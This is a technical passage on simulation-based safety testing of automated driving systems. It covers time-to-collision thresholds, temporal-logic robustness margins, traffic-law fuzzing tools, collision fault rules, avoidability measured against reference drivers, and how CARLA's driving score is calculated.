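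RSS can also report a breach that the ego vehicle did not cause. When a car cuts in, the gap can drop below the safe distance before the driving system has time to react. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) shows lane changes in which the gap was shorter than the RSS distance only during the first two seconds, and it classifies a scenario as risky only if the shortfall lasts. A criterion that fails a run at the first step below d_min would treat these brief shortfalls the same as minutes of tailgating.

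### How the threshold sets the rate

All of these measures need a threshold to produce a violation rate, and the choice of threshold can affect that rate more than the driving does. For example, ten runs might have lowest times to collision of 0 (a crash), 0.4, 0.75, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.5 seconds.

| Criterion | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 10% |
| Time to collision below 0.5 s | 2 | 20% |
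| Time to collision below 1.0 s | 4 | 40% |
| Time to collision below 1.2 s | 5 | 50% |
| Time to collision below 1.5 s | 7 | 70% |

Published thresholds differ by about this much. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark dataset of driving scenarios generated by language models, sets the limit at 0.5 seconds for an unsafe run and 1.0 second for a near miss. The cut-in run, whose lowest value was 0.75 seconds, is a near miss on that scale but fails de Gelder and Op den Camp's 1-second criterion. Testers can let readers apply their own limit by publishing the lowest value of every run or a curve of the violation rate against the threshold.

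Chandra Shekar and Arab's results show how much the choice of criterion can change the violation rate, and how easily such figures can be wrong. They ran 1,024 scenarios with CARLA's built-in autopilot, and 127 of them (12.4 percent) had collisions. For their other criterion, a time to collision below 1.2 seconds, they report "342 occurrences (33.4% of scenarios)". The change of criterion appears to nearly triple the rate.

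But 342 occurrences amount to 33.4 percent of scenarios only if no run contains more than one, and the mean and standard deviation of the lowest time to collision in each run rule this out. The mean is 3.42 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.15 seconds, so the 1.2-second limit lies 1.93 standard deviations below the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of any distribution can lie k or more standard deviations below its mean. With k = 1.93, that is 21 percent. If the mean and standard deviation are right, at most about 217 of the 1,024 runs went below the limit and some did so more than once, so the 33.4 percent is the number of occurrences per hundred runs, not the share of runs that went below the limit.

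The summary of individual scenarios also contains combinations of values that no single run could produce. For a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out suddenly, it lists a collision but a minimum distance of 30.01 metres. It also lists two drops in time to collision below 1.2 seconds, but a lowest value of 4.26 seconds. The collision rate is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on the distance or time-to-collision calculations.

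### Requirements as formulas

Distances and times to collision measure closeness, but many requirements also involve order and delay, such as stopping soon after a light turns red. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. Its basic statements compare a quantity in the trace with a number, such as "speed is at most 0.5 m/s". The words "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" combine these statements, and temporal operators specify when they must hold. The two most important are G, for "always", and F, for "eventually". An interval limits the time an operator covers, so F[0,3] means "at some moment within the next 3 seconds".

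If d is the distance to the nearest road user, "always keep at least 2 metres away" becomes

G (d ≥ 2).

If v is the ego vehicle's speed, and red_on is true only at the step when the light ahead turns red, "after a red light appears, stop within 3 seconds" becomes

G (red_on → F[0,3] (v ≤ 0.5)).

The arrow means "if … then". The limit of 0.5 m/s represents a standstill, because simulated speeds are rarely exactly zero. A usable version would add the condition that the stop line is close, because otherwise the rule would require a car 300 metres away to stop.

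From such a formula a program can calculate a verdict, and also a margin. The literature calls this margin "robustness", which has little to do with the stability under small changes that the first section described. The rules for calculating it are short:

| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| x ≤ c | c − x |
| not A | the margin of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
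| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| always A | the smallest margin of A in the interval |
| eventually A | the largest margin of A in the interval |

"And" takes the smaller of the two margins because both requirements must hold, and "always" likewise takes the smallest margin over time. "Or" takes the larger of the two margins, and "eventually" takes the largest over time, because one success is enough. "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B". A condition that is either true or false, like red_on, has no natural distance from failing, so a common convention gives it a margin of plus infinity when true and minus infinity when false.

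Here is a trace of five steps, one second apart, in which the ego vehicle stops at a red light and a pedestrian then walks past its bumper:

| Time | Distance d | Speed v | Light | d − 2 | 0.5 − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.0 m | 8.0 m/s | Green | 4.0 | −7.5 |
| 1 s | 4.5 m | 7.0 m/s | Turns red | 2.5 | −6.5 |
| 2 s | 3.0 m | 3.0 m/s | Red | 1.0 | −2.5 |
| 3 s | 2.6 m | 0.1 m/s | Red | 0.6 | 0.4 |
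| 4 s | 1.6 m | 0.2 m/s | Red | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The distance rule uses "always", so its margin is the smallest number in the d − 2 column, −0.4. The run violates the rule by 40 centimetres when the pedestrian passes.

For the red-light rule, only the step at 1 second matters, because red_on is false at all the others and "if … then" gives those steps a value of plus infinity. From 1 second, the interval [0,3] covers the steps from 1 to 4 seconds. "Eventually" takes the largest value of 0.5 − v among them, which is 0.4, so the ego vehicle obeyed the rule with a margin of 0.4 m/s.

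It seems unfair to blame a stationary car when a pedestrian walks close to it, so the tester might relax the distance rule to "always keep at least 2 metres away or be standing still", written G (d ≥ 2 or v ≤ 0.5). The margin for "or" at each step is the larger of the last two columns, which gives 4.0, 2.5, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3. The smallest is 0.3, so the run now passes. If the relaxed distance rule and the red-light rule are joined with "and", the margin of the whole specification is the smaller of 0.3 and 0.4, which is 0.3.

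### Traffic laws in LawBreaker

*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) uses this logic to test driving systems against a country's traffic laws. Earlier tools mostly checked whether the car arrived without hitting anything. The formulas in *LawBreaker* use variables a driver would recognise, such as the colour of the light ahead or whether a pedestrian with priority is in front, so the same formula works on any map. Sun and colleagues wrote 24 Chinese traffic laws as formulas and tested Apollo 5.0 and 6.0 in the LGSVL simulator. They gave the driving system the true positions of other road users, so perception errors did not affect the results.

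To translate traffic laws into formulas, LawBreaker had to settle points that the laws leave open. Article 38 says that vehicles that have crossed the stop line when the light turns yellow may continue, but it doesn't specify how promptly. In LawBreaker, a car already at the line must be moving within two time steps, and a car that still has room to stop must be almost stationary within three. Users can change these numbers, which changes what counts as breaking the law. Some laws were too vague to write as formulas, including a duty to obey the instructions of ferry staff. Others could be written as formulas but not tested, because the simulator lacked railway tracks and arrow-shaped traffic lights.

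Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the test cases also ended in accidents, 77 with version 5.0 and 96 with version 6.0. In some runs it rushed a yellow light and crashed. In others it hesitated at the line and then crossed on red. Sun and colleagues also list violations that were only inefficient, such as waiting at a green light. A violation rate based on traffic law therefore counts both dangerous and inefficient driving unless the tester separates them.

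### Steering a search with margins

LawBreaker's main use for the margin was to find violations. Verdicts are a poor guide for this, because every passing run looks the same. Return to the ego vehicle that always brakes 3 seconds into the cut-in, and vary only the initial gap:

| Initial gap | Verdict | Smallest gap in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Pass | 11.7 m |
| 45 m | Pass | 6.7 m |
| 40 m | Pass | 1.7 m |
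| 38 m | Fail | 0 m |

After the first two runs, the verdicts alone give a search no basis for choosing the next initial gap, so it could just as well try 60 metres. The margins show that the smallest gap shrank by 5 metres when the initial gap did, so a collision should occur at an initial gap of about 38 metres. Using the margin helps even more with dozens of parameters, because it shows which changes matter.

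Sun and colleagues applied this idea separately to each way of breaking a law. A rule of the form "always, if a or b, then c" can fail because a held without c or because b held without c, and LawBreaker searches for both. The laws it could test could be broken in 82 such ways. For each one, LawBreaker writes a formula for the violation, tries to raise that formula's margin, and reports a violation once the margin reaches zero. Its margins therefore have the opposite sign from those in the table above. A car that reaches 85 km/h under a limit of 80 has a margin of +5 in LawBreaker and −5 in the table's convention.

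The guided search then generated new test cases from those with the best margins. In each of six comparisons, it found more of the 82 ways of breaking the law than random test cases did, but only by 0.75 to 4.75, averaged over four runs of 420 test cases each. Random testing already found many of the violations in these scenarios, which limited how much a better guide could help.

A search guided by a margin can also get stuck, because repeatedly refining the best test cases so far tends to produce near-copies of them. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *ROMAN* when they ran LawBreaker in CARLA and it generated numerous identical trajectories for some of the other vehicles. Their tool, also called ROMAN, learns from 12,800 of LawBreaker's scenarios which combinations of vehicles and conditions yield high scores, and then generates new scenarios. They tested Apollo 8.0 against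 81 formulas for Chinese traffic rules. At junctions between two-way roads, ROMAN's scenarios contained 6.41 violations on average, compared with 4.11 for LawBreaker's. ROMAN also triggered violations of eight clauses there that LawBreaker missed.

In *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the temporal-logic margin with a score based on forbidden areas of the road. Their tool, SLaFE, uses a language model to work out where each law forbids the car to be. It then scores each test case by the share of the car's reachable area that lies inside the forbidden zone. With three hours of computing time, SLaFE made Apollo break all ten rules in their test, while LawBreaker made it break two. SLaFE also reuses promising test cases across similar laws, so the result does not isolate the effect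 of the score. But a forbidden zone can guide a search before the car comes near a violation, which a true-or-false condition such as a red light cannot do.

### Where margins mislead

The overall margin of 0.3 in the five-step trace is flawed because it came from comparing metres with metres per second, so it depends on the units. If the speeds are given in km/h, the standstill limit becomes 1.8 km/h, and the speed margins at 3 and 4 seconds become 1.44 and 1.08. The relaxed distance rule then has values of 4.0, 2.5, 1.0, 1.44 and 1.08, and the overall margin is 1.0. The margin has more than tripled, and it is now set at 2 seconds instead of 4, although the car's driving is unchanged. The verdict stays the same, because a change of units never changes a sign. However, a search would now be directed at shortening the distance at 2 seconds instead of raising the speed at 4 seconds.

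Testers can divide each margin by a typical value, so that, for example, half a metre too close counts as much as 5 km/h too fast. This removes the dependence on units but requires a judgement about how much each breach matters. Chi and colleagues make such a judgement explicit by multiplying each law's margin by a weight, which a language model derives from how severe and how common the violation is. They then keep the largest result. These weights don't correct for differences in units, so a law about speed can still outrank a law about distance because its numbers are larger.

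Because "always" and "and" keep only the smallest value, everything else in the run disappears. In the cut-in run, time to collision stayed below 1.2 seconds for 1.6 seconds and bottomed out at 0.75. Compare a run in which it dips to 0.70 for a tenth of a second and recovers. The second run has the worse margin, although the first spent sixteen times as long in danger. Westhofen and colleagues describe two measures that take duration into account. Time exposed is the total time below the threshold, 1.6 seconds for the cut-in run. Time integrated also counts how far below it the value was, by adding up the shortfall over time:

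TIT = ∫ (1.2 − TTC(t)) dt over the moments when TTC(t) is below 1.2.

The sum is about 0.5 s² for the cut-in run and at most 0.05 s² for the brief dip, so the ranking reverses. Any measure with a threshold can be summed in the same way. The sum can still hide a short, extreme moment in a long run, so it makes sense to report the worst value too.

The most serious doubt is whether a small margin in a test predicts crashes. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, argue that near-miss measures are convincing only close to zero. They find no agreement on where danger begins for times to collision between roughly 1.0 and 2.5 seconds, and they note that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. The link between near misses and crashes also varies with the setting, the threshold and the design of the study. Researchers have tried to estimate crash frequency from the most extreme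 near misses using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, but this depends on assumptions about the rarest events that are hard to check. Li and colleagues conclude that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking encounters by severity but not for estimating absolute risk. A tester can therefore use margins to decide which of a thousand runs to examine first, or to notice that a new software version brakes later, but halving the number of runs with a time to collision below 1.2 seconds does not show that the car will crash half as often.

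## Deciding which collisions count against the vehicle

Collisions are less open to dispute than near misses, but a raw count includes both those caused by the driving system's mistakes and those no driver could have avoided. Ghazal and colleagues reported about 91 collisions per 100 test cases, of which CARLA's built-in autopilot could have prevented only about 37, by their measure of avoidability.

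Search tools tend to produce collisions that the tested vehicle could not have avoided, because a program rewarded for collisions can steer another car into the vehicle's path. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model of a careful driver would have avoided the collisions from several such tools. The model would have avoided 7 percent of the collisions from a tool called STRIVE, 45 percent of those from SafeSim, and 89 percent of those from their own tool, CARS, which they designed to produce avoidable collisions. A high collision rate on STRIVE's test cases is therefore weak evidence against a driving system.

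Some collisions can be excused because the vehicle could not physically have avoided them. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) places an object in the ego vehicle's path and classifies the collision as unavoidable if constant braking at up to 8 m/s² would not prevent it. With half a second of warning, collisions were unavoidable in 22 percent of the samples in one of its datasets and 28 percent in the other. Few collisions are this easy to classify. For the others, testers have examined how the vehicles touched, changed the driving system's settings, or replaced the system with a reference driver.

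### Fault rules based on the contact

A fault rule assigns blame from facts in the trace, such as who was moving and which part of the ego vehicle made contact. NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests four-second plans in recorded traffic, needs such a rule because the recorded cars don't react to the ego vehicle. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, list three cases in which the ego vehicle is at fault:

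- It hits something stationary.
- Its front hits anything.
- Its side makes contact while it is in an intersection or across more than one lane.

A run scores 1 if it has no at-fault collision, 0.5 if it has one with a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 for anything worse.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, present a benchmark called BehaviorBench with a more detailed rule. It amounts to a series of questions, and the first "yes" decides the case:

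1. Is the other road user a pedestrian or cyclist? The ego vehicle is at fault.
2. Is the ego vehicle stationary, meaning slower than 0.1 m/s? It is not at fault.
3. Is the other vehicle stationary? The ego vehicle is at fault.
4. Is the other vehicle ahead, within a 60-degree cone, with the gap closing at more than 0.5 m/s? The ego vehicle is at fault.
5. Is the ego vehicle changing lanes, meaning that it overlaps at least two lanes and has drifted more than 0.3 metres sideways? It is at fault.

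If every answer is "no", the ego vehicle is not at fault. That leaves most contacts from the side or from behind.

Neither rule accounts for who had priority at a junction. If a crossing car runs a red light and hits the ego vehicle's side, the collision counts against the ego vehicle under NAVSIM's rule but not under BehaviorBench's. The results are the same if the ego vehicle was the one that ran the red light, so NAVSIM's rule is wrong in the first case and BehaviorBench's is wrong in the second.

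Both rules can miss a crash that the driving system causes by braking needlessly. For example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s on a clear road when its perception module misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle, and it brakes to a standstill at 8 m/s². A car 20 metres behind starts braking 1.15 seconds later at 7.6 m/s². That car needs 49 metres to stop but has only 45, so it hits the ego vehicle from behind. NAVSIM records no fault because rear contact is not among its three cases, and BehaviorBench records none because the ego vehicle is stationary, which rules out fault at the second question.

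Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues handle this case better in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* by distinguishing the initiator of a conflict from the responder. The initiator makes a surprising move, and the responder has to deal with it. A vehicle that stops unexpectedly in the road is an initiator, even if the other car hits it from behind. To apply this distinction, a tester would have to check whether anything was in the ego vehicle's path when it braked.

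Needless braking explains few of the rear-end collisions in replayed traffic. In AETHER, Li and colleagues found that only 6 percent of the collisions they did not blame on the ego vehicle followed braking harder than 4 m/s². Most happened only because the replayed cars could not react. When Li and colleagues made the cars react, the collisions that the fault rule excluded fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired runs. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Li and colleagues have not tested whether the reactive traffic behaves like real traffic.

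Fault rules may also reward driving systems for taking the right of way when it is unsafe. Suppose the ego vehicle has a green light and a car is approaching from the left too fast to stop. A careful driver would wait. If the driving system proceeds and is hit in the side, BehaviorBench's rule does not count the collision as its fault. Developers who tune the system to reduce at-fault collisions therefore have no reason to make it wait. BehaviorBench's overall score limits this problem, because any collision ends the run and a run that ends short of its goal scores zero. The at-fault collision rate, when quoted alone, leaves these collisions out.

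The blanket rule for pedestrians and cyclists errs in the opposite direction. BehaviorBench replays their recorded movements, so a cyclist can ride into a stationary ego vehicle and the collision still counts against the vehicle. But the rule does prevent developers from dismissing a collision with a jaywalker as someone else's fault.

### Avoidability by reconfiguration

In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) asked whether the same driving system could have avoided the collision with different settings, regardless of blame. As Tran, Riviere and colleagues explain in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, the path planner compares possible paths by adding up weighted penalties, for example for harsh acceleration or for a dangerous situation. The tester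 repeats the same test case with different weights, and the collision counts as avoidable if any set of weights prevents it.

In the cut-in, a planner that puts too much weight on comfort might delay braking until 3 seconds. With more weight on danger, it might brake at 1 second and keep a wide gap. That would show that this vehicle, with its own sensors and brakes, could have avoided the crash. The new weights would also give the engineers a possible repair, but they would still have to test it in other scenarios, since weights that prevent one collision may cause another.

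Tran and colleagues object that the definition works only for planners with adjustable weights of this kind. An end-to-end system may have no such weights. Even in a modular system, the fault may lie in perception, control or the planner's logic. If the perception module never detects the other car, no choice of weights will prevent the collision, and the method classes it as unavoidable even though a serious defect caused it. The definition also makes comparisons unfair, because a system with a rigid planner will have fewer "avoidable" collisions than one with a flexible planner, even if both crash in the same test cases.

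### Avoidability by a reference driver

Testers can use a reference driver, a model of a competent driver, to judge every system by the same standard. They keep the other road users' movements the same, replace the driving system with the model, and calculate whether the collision would still have happened. If the model avoids the collision, the driving system should have avoided it too.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association built a widely used model of this kind, called the careful driver. Tran and colleagues describe how it reacts to a cut-in. The driver perceives the risk once the other car has moved 0.375 metres sideways. Judging the risk takes another 0.4 seconds, and getting the brakes to act takes 0.75 seconds, a figure that Japanese police and courts also use. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², close to an emergency stop.

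In the cut-in from the first section, the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and the other car at 20 m/s, moving sideways at 1 m/s. The careful driver starts braking after

0.375 + 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.525 seconds.

By then the gap has shrunk by 15.3 metres, and it shrinks by another 9.5 metres while the driver brakes. The careful driver therefore avoids a collision whenever the initial gap is more than about 25 metres. The driving system that always braked at 3 seconds needed a gap of about 38 metres.

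| Initial gap | Driving system that brakes at 3 s | Careful driver | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 1.7 m to spare | 15.3 m to spare | No collision |
| 30 m | Collision | 5.3 m to spare | Avoidable collision |
| 20 m | Collision | Collision | Unavoidable for this reference driver |

Both collisions would count against the ego vehicle under NAVSIM's and BehaviorBench's fault rules, because in each one its front hits a car ahead. Comparing the ego vehicle with the reference driver distinguishes the collision caused by a late reaction from the one where a cut-in left too little time to avoid a crash.

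UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses the same idea. As Xiao and colleagues explain, it judges an automated system against a "careful and competent" driver. There are several models of this driver, including the Japanese model and the fuzzy safety model, which brakes gently at moderate risk and harder as the risk grows. Xiao and colleagues applied both to the collisions that CARS generated and added a driver based on RSS, the safe-distance rules from the previous section. The fuzzy model would have avoided 88.7 percent of the collisions, the Japanese model 79.7 percent and the RSS driver 97.1 percent. All three would have avoided 73.8 percent, and none would have avoided 2.2 percent. The choice of model can change the result considerably, so an avoidable-collision rate should always come with the name of the model.

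### Waymo's attentive driver

Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, a self-driving company, criticise the fixed reaction times in such models. People react faster when a car looms up suddenly than when a situation develops slowly, and it is often unclear when to start measuring the reaction time. Waymo's alternative is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Its response time depends on how the situation unfolds, and Waymo fitted it to data from real crashes and near-crashes. The modelled driver is always sober and watching the road, and Scanlon and colleagues say no human is that consistent.

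They compared this model with Waymo's driving system in simulations of fatal crashes that had happened around Chandler, Arizona. In 16 of these, Waymo's system faced a conflict that required an emergency manoeuvre. It prevented 12 of the 16 collisions, and the model prevented 10. Waymo's system reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 percent, and the model reduced it by 84 percent. A difference of two collisions is small with so few cases, but Waymo's system also left a lower injury risk than the model in every case.

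Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, turned the comparison into a release test. The test covers emergencies that other road users start, with scenarios grouped by the type of conflict and by who else is involved. Waymo's system has to do at least about as well as the model in each group, so good results with cars cannot make up for poor results with cyclists. Waymo (2022) reported comparable or better performance than the model, both for collisions in general and for those that could cause serious injury. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur in traffic, so the results do not give a crash rate for the road. Waymo also designed both the benchmark and the system it tested.

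The attentive driver takes over at the moment of conflict, at the driving system's current speed and position. This tests only the emergency response, so it can excuse the system's earlier mistakes. Suppose the ego vehicle is doing 60 km/h in a 30 km/h zone when a child steps out 25 metres ahead. With the careful driver's reaction times, a car needs about 42 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 17 metres from 30 km/h. A reference driver who starts at 60 km/h hits the child, so the collision counts as unavoidable. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out this earlier part of driving, which they call conflict avoidance. Testers can include it by starting the reference driver earlier, at a lawful speed.

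### U-turns and swerves

Tran and colleagues used the careful driver to build a benchmark from two scenarios that other test tools had neglected. In one, an oncoming car makes a U-turn across the ego vehicle's side of the road. In the other, an oncoming car swerves into the ego vehicle's lane to get around an obstacle and then returns. The careful driver notices the danger when a corner of the oncoming car enters the ego vehicle's side of the road (for a U-turn) or its lane (for a swerve). It then reacts with the delays above and can only brake.

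The researchers simulated the careful driver at many combinations of speed and distance. A test case is avoidable if the careful driver gets through it without a collision. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the formal definition and the experiments follow this rule.) The boundary between avoidable and unavoidable cases is sharp. For example, if the ego vehicle drives at 20 km/h in the second lane from the centre and a car starts its U-turn at 10 km/h, the careful driver collides at a distance of 15 metres but not at 16.

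For the experiments, they chose cases just on the avoidable side of the boundary and ran each one three times. They tested Autoware, an open-source modular driving system, at 14 to 40 km/h. They also tested six learned end-to-end agents, but only at 14 km/h, because some of these cannot drive much faster. They then added an automatic emergency braking program to Autoware that brakes hard whenever the time to collision with a detected object falls below 2 seconds. With this program, they repeated all of Autoware's swerve cases and the U-turns at 20 km/h or more with the ego vehicle in the lane further from the centre. Autoware had already completed all the other U-turns without a collision.

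| Driving system | Collisions in U-turn runs | Collisions in swerve runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 9 of 72 | 44 of 72 | 53 of 144 |
| Six learned agents | 31 of 72 | 89 of 108 | 120 of 180 |
| Autoware with emergency braking | 0 of 30 | 3 of 72 | 3 of 102 |
| Total | 40 of 174 | 136 of 252 | 176 of 426 |

The systems collided in 41 percent of runs, all in cases where the careful driver would have avoided a collision. In every case, at least one system avoided a collision in at least one run, which supports the claim that the collisions were avoidable.

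The totals for Autoware and the learned agents are not directly comparable, because Autoware was also tested at higher speeds. At 14 km/h, Autoware collided in 5 of 30 runs and the agents in 120 of 180. One agent, LAV (Learning from All Vehicles), had no collisions in its 18 swerve runs, while the other five collided in 89 of their 90. All six of LAV's collisions happened in U-turns with the ego vehicle in the lane further from the centre, a scenario in which Autoware had no collisions at 14 km/h.

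In the 102 runs that used the same test cases, Autoware collided 53 times without emergency braking and 3 times with it. It avoided some collisions only narrowly, with a time to collision as low as 0.02 seconds. The scenarios had no car behind the ego vehicle, so they could not show whether the extra braking would cause rear-end collisions.

The traces suggest why Autoware needed the help. In one U-turn collision, it detected the other car but predicted, 1.7 seconds before impact, that the car would drive diagonally off the road. It corrected the prediction only 0.7 seconds before impact. That would have been too late even for the careful driver, who needs 1.15 seconds after noticing a danger just to start braking. Calò and colleagues' method might have classified this collision as unavoidable, since changing the planner's weights does not correct a wrong prediction.

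Tran and colleagues selected cases at the limit of what a careful driver can manage, so the 41 percent figure is not an estimate of how often these systems would crash in ordinary U-turns and swerves.

### When steering would have helped

A driver who only brakes will have some collisions that steering would have avoided. The distance needed to stop grows with the square of speed, while the distance needed to move aside grows only in proportion to speed. Leaving out reaction time, a car at 30 m/s needs 59 metres to stop at 7.6 m/s². Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes 0.9 seconds, during which the car travels 27 metres. Suppose a stationary obstacle appears 40 metres ahead and the next lane is empty. If the reference driver can only brake, the collision isn't counted against the vehicle, even though a swerve would have prevented it. At 10 m/s steering no longer has an advantage, because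 stopping takes 7 metres and moving aside takes 9.

Xiao and colleagues found this limit at roundabouts, where cars approach on curves and from the side. Their fuzzy model, which changes the ego vehicle's speed but not its path, would have avoided 57.5 percent of the roundabout collisions, compared with 88.7 percent of those in the urban dataset. They attribute part of the drop to the fact that the model cannot steer.

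Tran and colleagues defend braking alone as a minimum because any driving system should be able to brake, whereas not every system has the abilities that steering requires. A collision that braking would have prevented is therefore a clear failure. But this argument does not justify labelling the other collisions "unavoidable", since steering might have prevented some of them. Testers should report the number of collisions that the braking driver would have prevented as a lower limit on the number that some driver could have prevented.

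Adding steering to the reference creates other difficulties. Kusano and colleagues simulate their attentive driver three times, braking only, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best result. They concede that a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcomes. Ghazal and colleagues assume an even more capable driver. Their measure labels a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before it, the ego vehicle had 5 metres of space to the side or enough distance to stop. The measure allows no reaction time, so at 20 m/s it requires 32 metres for stopping, while the careful driver needs 55. It also does not check whether the car had time to move into the space beside it.

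Recorded human driving can also serve as a reference for judging whether a collision was avoidable. *LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* starts from videos in which a human driver got through safely by braking, steering or both. But its search changes the other road users' positions and speeds, so the human's success does not prove that a collision in the altered test case was avoidable.

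### Sorting thirty collisions

Suppose a driving system collides in 30 of 100 test cases, each run once. The tester applies BehaviorBench's fault rule, then runs the careful driver from the start of each test case.

| What happened | Runs | At fault? | Avoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car cut in 30 m ahead and the ego vehicle braked late | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| A car cut in 20 m ahead | 9 | Yes | No |
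| The ego vehicle braked for a shadow and the car behind hit it | 3 | No | Yes |
| The ego vehicle slowed for a queue and a replayed car behind drove on | 9 | No | No |

The collision rate is 30 percent, the at-fault rate 18 percent and the avoidable rate 12 percent. Nine collisions are both at-fault and avoidable. The other three avoidable collisions are needless stops that the fault rule missed, and they count as avoidable because the careful driver would not have braked for a shadow. The avoidable rate does not count the nine cut-ins that left too little time to brake, although a reference driver who could steer might have avoided some of them.

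A tester looking for defects should start with the 12 avoidable collisions. A tester calculating a violation rate also has to reconsider the denominator. If the careful driver would have collided in 18 of the 100 test cases and avoided a collision in the other 82, the driving system failed in 12 of 82 avoidable cases, or 15 percent. If the tester then adds 100 more cut-ins at 20 metres, all of which end in a collision, the collision rate rises from 30 to 65 percent and the at-fault rate from 18 to 59 percent. Avoidable collisions fall from 12 to 6 percent of all runs, but the rate among avoidable cases stays at 15 percent.

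## Choosing between pass-or-fail verdicts and graded scores

A violation rate counts every collision equally, whether the ego vehicle scrapes a parked van at walking pace or hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h. A graded score can distinguish these collisions, but somebody has to decide how many scrapes are as bad as one injured pedestrian.

### What verdicts and grades can show

The average of many pass-or-fail verdicts is a violation rate, which estimates the probability that another run drawn in the same way will fail. An average grade does not estimate a probability, and very different driving can produce the same average. For example, two driving systems could each complete 100 routes on the CARLA leaderboard with an average score of 80 out of 100. The first might run one stop sign on every route and score 80 each time. The second might drive 60 routes perfectly, scoring 100 on each, and hit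 one pedestrian on each of the other 40, scoring 50.

A pass-or-fail verdict avoids this confusion only if its criterion is well chosen. If any infraction fails a route, the first system passes none and the second passes 60 percent, so the second looks better even though it hit 40 pedestrians. If only collisions fail a route, the first system correctly ranks higher.

Pass-or-fail verdicts also discard information, so a tester needs more runs to detect a difference. Cancer researchers have the same problem when they count a treatment as successful only if tumours shrink by at least 30 percent. *A response‐adaptive randomization procedure for multi‐armed clinical trials with normally distributed outcomes* explains that this reduces statistical power and raises the question of where to put the cut-off.

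When failures are rare, pass-or-fail verdicts can require many more runs than graded scores to detect an improvement. Suppose the smallest gap in each cut-in run follows a bell curve with an average of 8 metres and a standard deviation of 3 metres, and a new software version raises the average to 9 metres. Comparing the average gaps takes about 140 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the 5 percent significance level. If the tester records only whether the gap fell below 2 metres, the violation rates are 2.3 and 1.0 percent, and the same chance of detection takes about 1,500 runs of each version.

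The saving from using graded scores is useful only if the average score changes along with the results in dangerous cases. A software version that leaves more room in easy cut-ins but still brakes late in tight ones would improve the average without preventing any collisions.

### The CARLA driving score

The main result on the CARLA leaderboard is a grade called the driving score. For each route, it multiplies the percentage of the route completed, R, by an infraction penalty, P, and the final score is the average over all routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the penalty as a product:

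P = ∏ pⱼ^nⱼ,

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and pⱼ is the factor for that type. In version 2.1, CARLA replaced the product with

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ·nⱼ),

where cⱼ is a coefficient that is larger for worse infractions.

| Infraction | Factor p in version 2.0 | Coefficient c in version 2.1 | Penalty for one such infraction in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
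| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A single infraction lowers the score by almost the same amount in both versions, but repeated infractions lower it more in version 2.0. Five vehicle collisions leave 0.6⁵ = 7.8 percent of the score in version 2.0 and 1/(1 + 5 × 0.7) = 22.2 percent in version 2.1. Driving scores from different papers may not be comparable because researchers still use both formulas. *Safety2Drive* (2025) divides by the weighted sum, while *SafeDrive* (2026) multiplies the old factors.

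The weights are value judgements. In version 2.1, hitting a pedestrian lowers the score exactly as much as running four stop signs. In version 2.0, running two red lights lowered the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian, because 0.7² is 0.49. The speed of the impact doesn't affect the penalty in either version.

How to treat slow driving is another such judgement. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives two driving scores for the model Hydra-NeXt: 65.89 when slow driving reduces the score, and 73.86 under a protocol that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit.

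### Why stopping early paid

Version 2.0 could reward a driving system for giving up. Suppose a system has five vehicle collisions per route, spread evenly, so that it has had 5x collisions on average by the time it has completed a fraction x of the route. Its score if it stops there is

S(x) = 100 · x · 0.6^(5x).

Driving further raises x but also adds collisions, each of which removes 40 percent of everything earned so far. The slope of the curve is

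S′(x) = 100 · 0.6^(5x) · (1 + 5x · ln 0.6),

which is zero when x = 1/(5 × 0.511) = 0.39. Beyond that point, the score falls. In version 2.1 the same driving scores 100x/(1 + 3.5x), which always rises with x.

| Share of the route completed | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0 | 11.8 |
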